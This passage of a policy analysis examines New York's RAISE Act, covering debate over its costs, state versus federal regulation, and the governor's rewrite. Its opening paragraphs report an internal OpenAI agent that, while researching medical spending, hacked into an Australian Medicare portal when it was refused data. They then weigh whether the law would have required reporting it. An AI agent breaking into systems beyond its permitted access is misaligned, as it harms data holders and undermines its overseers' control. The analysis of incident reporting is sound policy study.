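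Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a breach by an internal OpenAI agent, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, the agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

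OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) reported the prime minister's anger at the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

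Suppose the June 2025 text had been in force and the agent ran on a frontier model with the required link to New York. The Assembly's definition of a safety incident includes a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Breaking into the portal seems to fit, because the task was to research spending. OpenAI could reply that the agent was still pursuing its assigned task, but by forbidden means. The definition also includes the critical failure of a technical or administrative control, but that would be harder to show for an agent running without the usual safeguards.

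The event would also have to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm means mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. I think the better argument is that the breach meets this standard, because an agent that hacks a government system when nobody asked it to might do the same to a hospital or a power grid. A company could still argue that reading health statistics falls far short of it. A cautious company would report the breach, but a less cautious one could use the wording to justify staying silent.

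OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation". The bill's definition of deployment excludes training and evaluation, so its pre-deployment duties might not yet have applied to this model. The duty to report incidents has no exception for training or evaluation.

If the breach qualified, the 72-hour deadline would have passed by August 15 at the latest, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks that OpenAI took to document the breach, because the 72 hours start only when a developer learns of an incident or of facts that point to one. The report would have gone to two New York state offices, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

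## Cost, innovation and whether a state should act

Mary Beth Walsh raised two questions on the floor: what safety plans would cost, and why New York should be the state to require them. A member could ask both and still accept that the plans would do some good. Trade associations and policy groups had made the same case in more detail outside the chamber.

### The opponents' case

Eight such groups, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Business Software Alliance, signed the letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They argued mainly that having to review and document each model before release would slow developers, who improve their models by testing and revising them quickly. An established company could absorb the delay more easily than a new competitor. The signatories counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York. Few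 would ever train a frontier model, but many build products on other companies' models, so they would suffer if a better model arrived late or if its developer kept it out of the state.

The signatories also objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse, which they compared to blaming a carmaker for every accident. They warned that New York would become a "de facto national regulator" because the bill applied to companies wherever they were based. They asked instead for laws against specific misuses. Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, also wanted rules for particular uses, such as AI in health care decisions. Its president, Julie Samuels, said in WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* that the group did not oppose state regulation as such, though it would prefer a national standard.

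Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, argued that training a model to behave well prevents accidents better than it prevents deliberate misuse, and that getting the materials is the harder part of making a weapon. Developers were already turning to filters and monitoring outside the model. He thought a law that treated the model as the main point of control would impose paperwork on the wrong part of the system.

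Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected mainly to the bill's legal uncertainty. The bill banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" but gave no examples, metrics or probabilities, which left the attorney general wide discretion. The article quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that generally favors regulation, who called some key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

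Much of this criticism was out of date by June 12. The B print had dropped the yearly audits that the coalition attacked and that Rinehart and Reason Foundation still listed among the bill's requirements. The coalition and Rinehart also described fines based on a company's computing costs. Reason Foundation put the casualty threshold at 100 million people instead of 100. The coalition suggested that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but the final bill did not require it. Rinehart's point about filters is also weaker than it looks, because the bill let a company choose its safeguards, which could include filters and monitoring.

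The complaint about "unreasonable risk" is stronger. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court to fine a company. But she would have chosen whom to sue, and a developer could not have known before a release what risks a court would consider unreasonable. Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported the bill, defended the standard as Bores did, saying it was flexible and had long been used in other fields. But courts in those fields have had decades of cases to work from, and there were none about frontier models.

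### Would it help or hinder New York?

Walsh asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York. Bores answered that it would help, because it would protect developers from their own mistakes. Encode AI made a similar argument, comparing safety rules to seatbelts and warning that one irresponsible company could disrupt the whole industry.

That is plausible, since a disaster would probably bring much harsher laws. But the argument is about the whole industry, and Walsh had asked about New York. If the bill prevented a disaster, careful developers everywhere would benefit, while New York alone would bear any loss of business. Neither Bores nor his opponents had good evidence about the size of either effect.

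Encode AI also dismissed the threat that developers would leave. It pointed out that opponents had predicted an exodus over three earlier New York measures, on children's social media feeds, health data and the right to repair electronics, and that no exodus had followed. This is thin evidence, because in June 2025 the health data bill had not become law and the restrictions on social media feeds were still waiting for the attorney general's rules.

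A stronger reason to doubt that companies would leave New York is that the bill applied to any frontier model deployed there. A company that moved its office to New Jersey would still be covered unless it also stopped serving New Yorkers. Few companies would give up a market of about 20 million people, including much of the country's financial industry, to avoid writing a safety plan. A short delay in offering a new model there seems more plausible.

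Encode AI was right that the bill placed no duties on companies below the spending threshold. It also argued that startups would benefit from more confidence in the models they build on, but this only partly answers the coalition's point about indirect costs. How much a startup would lose depends on how long compliance would delay a model's release, which depends on how much work the bill would add.

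### One full-time employee

On cost, Bores cited an estimate of one full-time employee, which he attributed to an opposition memo. The memo was likely an article that Rinehart published the day before the debate, though this is unconfirmed. Rinehart wrote that the first year's work would mean "effectively requiring a full-time employee".

Rinehart got his figures by asking several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. At 2,080 working hours a year, this comes to 0.5 to 1.35 full-time employees in the first year and 0.13 to 0.77 in later years.

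These figures are weak evidence because a language model reading a bill has no payroll records or compliance experience to draw on. The range shows only how much the models' estimates differed, so the true figure could easily lie outside it. Rinehart had already tried the method on three other AI bills and found that the models' estimates were often close to the official ones, though their estimates of ongoing costs were higher. But official estimates are forecasts too, and he suspected they were too low. He took the wide range for the RAISE Act as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be. Bores presented the same estimate as a concession from his opponents.

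It is also unclear what the hours include. At a company that already tests its models, one person could keep a safety plan up to date, file reports and answer lawyers' questions, but could not run a trial like Anthropic's on biological weapons. The estimate is therefore more believable as a measure of the added paperwork for a careful company than of all the work for a company starting from nothing. The B print should have been somewhat cheaper to comply with than the bill Rinehart described, because it did not require an audit.

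The cost would be small for these companies even if the estimate were far off. The table assumes an hour of skilled work costs $250, or $520,000 a year for a full-time employee.

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ten times the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the first year | 1,070 | 2,810 | 28,100 |
| Full-time employees | 0.5 | 1.35 | 13.5 |
| Cost | $0.27 million | $0.70 million | $7.0 million |
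| Share of a $100 million training run | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Share of a $10 million fine | 3% | 7% | 70% |

Since $100 million was the minimum for a model trained from scratch, the shares would be even lower for most covered companies. The maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation would pay one such employee for about 19 years, and the $30 million maximum for a later violation would pay for about 58 years, so a company that compared only these costs would comply.

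The table leaves out the cost of delay. If a new model earned $1 million a day, holding it back for a month to finish testing would cost $30 million, more than forty times the highest estimate of staff costs. Bores's figure omits this cost, which was the coalition's main concern. However, the bill set no waiting period, and a company that already tested its models before release would have little reason to wait longer. Bores was probably right that compliance would be cheap for the leading developers, but the memo was poor evidence for this.

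### Leaving it to Washington

Walsh asked whether a federal law would be preferable, and Bores agreed that it would. Daniel Norber asked why New York could not rely on existing federal agencies. Bores called this a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies", a jab at the Republicans, Norber's own party. He could have answered more informatively that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Bores's bill, and that President Trump had revoked the order on his first day back in office.

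In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax bill. A Senate committee then softened the ban, WRVO reported, so that a state could still regulate AI if it gave up federal broadband funding. Hochul wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the House version. If the ban had become law, it could have blocked the RAISE Act before it took effect.

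The federal proposal closest to passing would have removed state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place, so members who wanted to wait for Washington were not choosing between a state law and a federal one. On July 1, less than three weeks after the Assembly's vote, the Senate struck the ban on state rules from the tax bill by 99 votes to 1. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) suggested that removing the ban might help the movement for state laws gain momentum.

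Bores gave his fullest answer on whether to leave AI regulation to Congress that November, in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*. He agreed that a patchwork of state laws was a real problem and that having 50 sets of rules forever would be bad. But he thought states should try out policies so that Congress could then adopt the best ones. He noted that New York had passed 774 laws in 2023, compared with 27 in Congress, and that it regularly revised its laws. He said he would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

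The idea of states as laboratories fits AI regulation imperfectly. When one state changes its school funding, its neighbors can watch the results without being affected. A developer sells the same model in every state and will probably write one safety plan for all of them, so the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. The coalition's complaint that a state would become a national regulator is therefore fair. But it is strongest if Congress is about to act, and Encode AI observed that Congress had passed almost no major technology regulation in more than 20 years.

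### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill with its sponsor and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. She signs the bill that the legislature passed, and the legislature later passes a second bill with the agreed changes. Companies that had failed to stop the RAISE Act in June therefore had another six months to seek changes.

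AI developers had long sought changes to the RAISE Act. Bores told Tech Brew that he sent all the major developers a first draft in August 2024 and a second that December, and received marked-up copies both times. By late 2025, AI companies were urging Governor Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cited people who had seen Hochul's December proposal and said she had replaced the bill's text with wording nearly identical to that of California's SB 53. A person familiar with the negotiations said her version dropped the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of harm and the requirement to report security incidents. The second omission is puzzling because SB 53 also requires incident reports. The source may have meant the broader reporting rule in the June bill.

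Hochul signed the June bill on December 19, 2025, after the two sides had agreed on a replacement. In the last days before the signing, the sponsors won back some of what they had lost. In their press release on the signing, published by the New York State Senate, they listed provisions that went beyond California's law, including a dedicated oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, where California allowed 15 days. They also claimed that the law "expands access" to those reports, which means access for other government bodies, since the final text exempts the reports from New York's public records law.

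The replacement, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, passed the Senate 58 to 1 without debate on January 28, 2026, according to the New York State Senate's transcript. Mark Walczyk, a Republican, cast the only vote against it. He also cast the only vote against five other bills that afternoon, so his opposition probably had little to do with AI. The Assembly passed the bill on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

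### What changed

The chapter amendment repealed the whole article that the June bill had created and replaced it with a new one. The text published by the New York State Legislature keeps the act's name and general purpose but differs on most of the points members had argued about.

| | June 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates |
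| Smaller developers of frontier models | No duties | Must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No separate rule |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Results of risk assessments | Company keeps them | Large developers publish summaries |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
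| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division receive documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for |

The switch to a revenue threshold partly addresses the coalition's worry about new competitors. A startup that raised a billion dollars and spent most of it on training would have been a large developer under the June bill, but under the enacted law it is exempt from the main duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

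The enacted law dropped the ban on risky releases, so it no longer sets a standard of reasonable safety for releasing a model. That change matters more than the lower fines. The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety plan. A company that writes a weak plan, follows it and releases a dangerous model may have done none of these things. However, the plan must describe how the company sets risk thresholds and uses outside evaluators, and having to publish it may shame a company into writing a better one.

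The fines are also small enough that a company might weigh paying them against complying. At the salary assumed above, $1 million pays for less than two years of one employee's work. Complying would still cost less than a fine if the work is mostly paperwork, as Rinehart's figures suggest. A fine of that size would do little to make a company delay a valuable release, although the attorney general could seek a separate fine for each violation.

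The RAISE Act now requires faster incident reporting than California's law but covers fewer incidents than the June bill did. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, no one was injured, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach unless the agent had deceived it in this way. The office might still have learned something, because large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

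Reason Foundation's worry about executive power applies differently to the enacted law. The attorney general no longer has to argue about what risk is unreasonable, but the new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Unlike the June bill, the enacted law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office and pay their share of its costs before they can operate a frontier model in the state.

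### Federal pre-emption after the signing

OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law that Hochul signed, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the act. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still campaigned against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. The group had $100 million and made him its first target. In December 2025 it ran ads saying that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs".

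The threat of federal pre-emption had also returned. On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the bill, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that New York's act conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that the state is regulating interstate commerce, as the coalition's objection to the bill's reach outside New York suggests. That argument would be hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

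Congress could override the act more simply by passing a statute, but by early December 2026 it had not done so, and the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Under the enacted text, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as New York's, the state office may let developers follow those instead, as long as they send New York copies of their reports. This would give Walsh the federal solution she had asked about, but only for incident reports.
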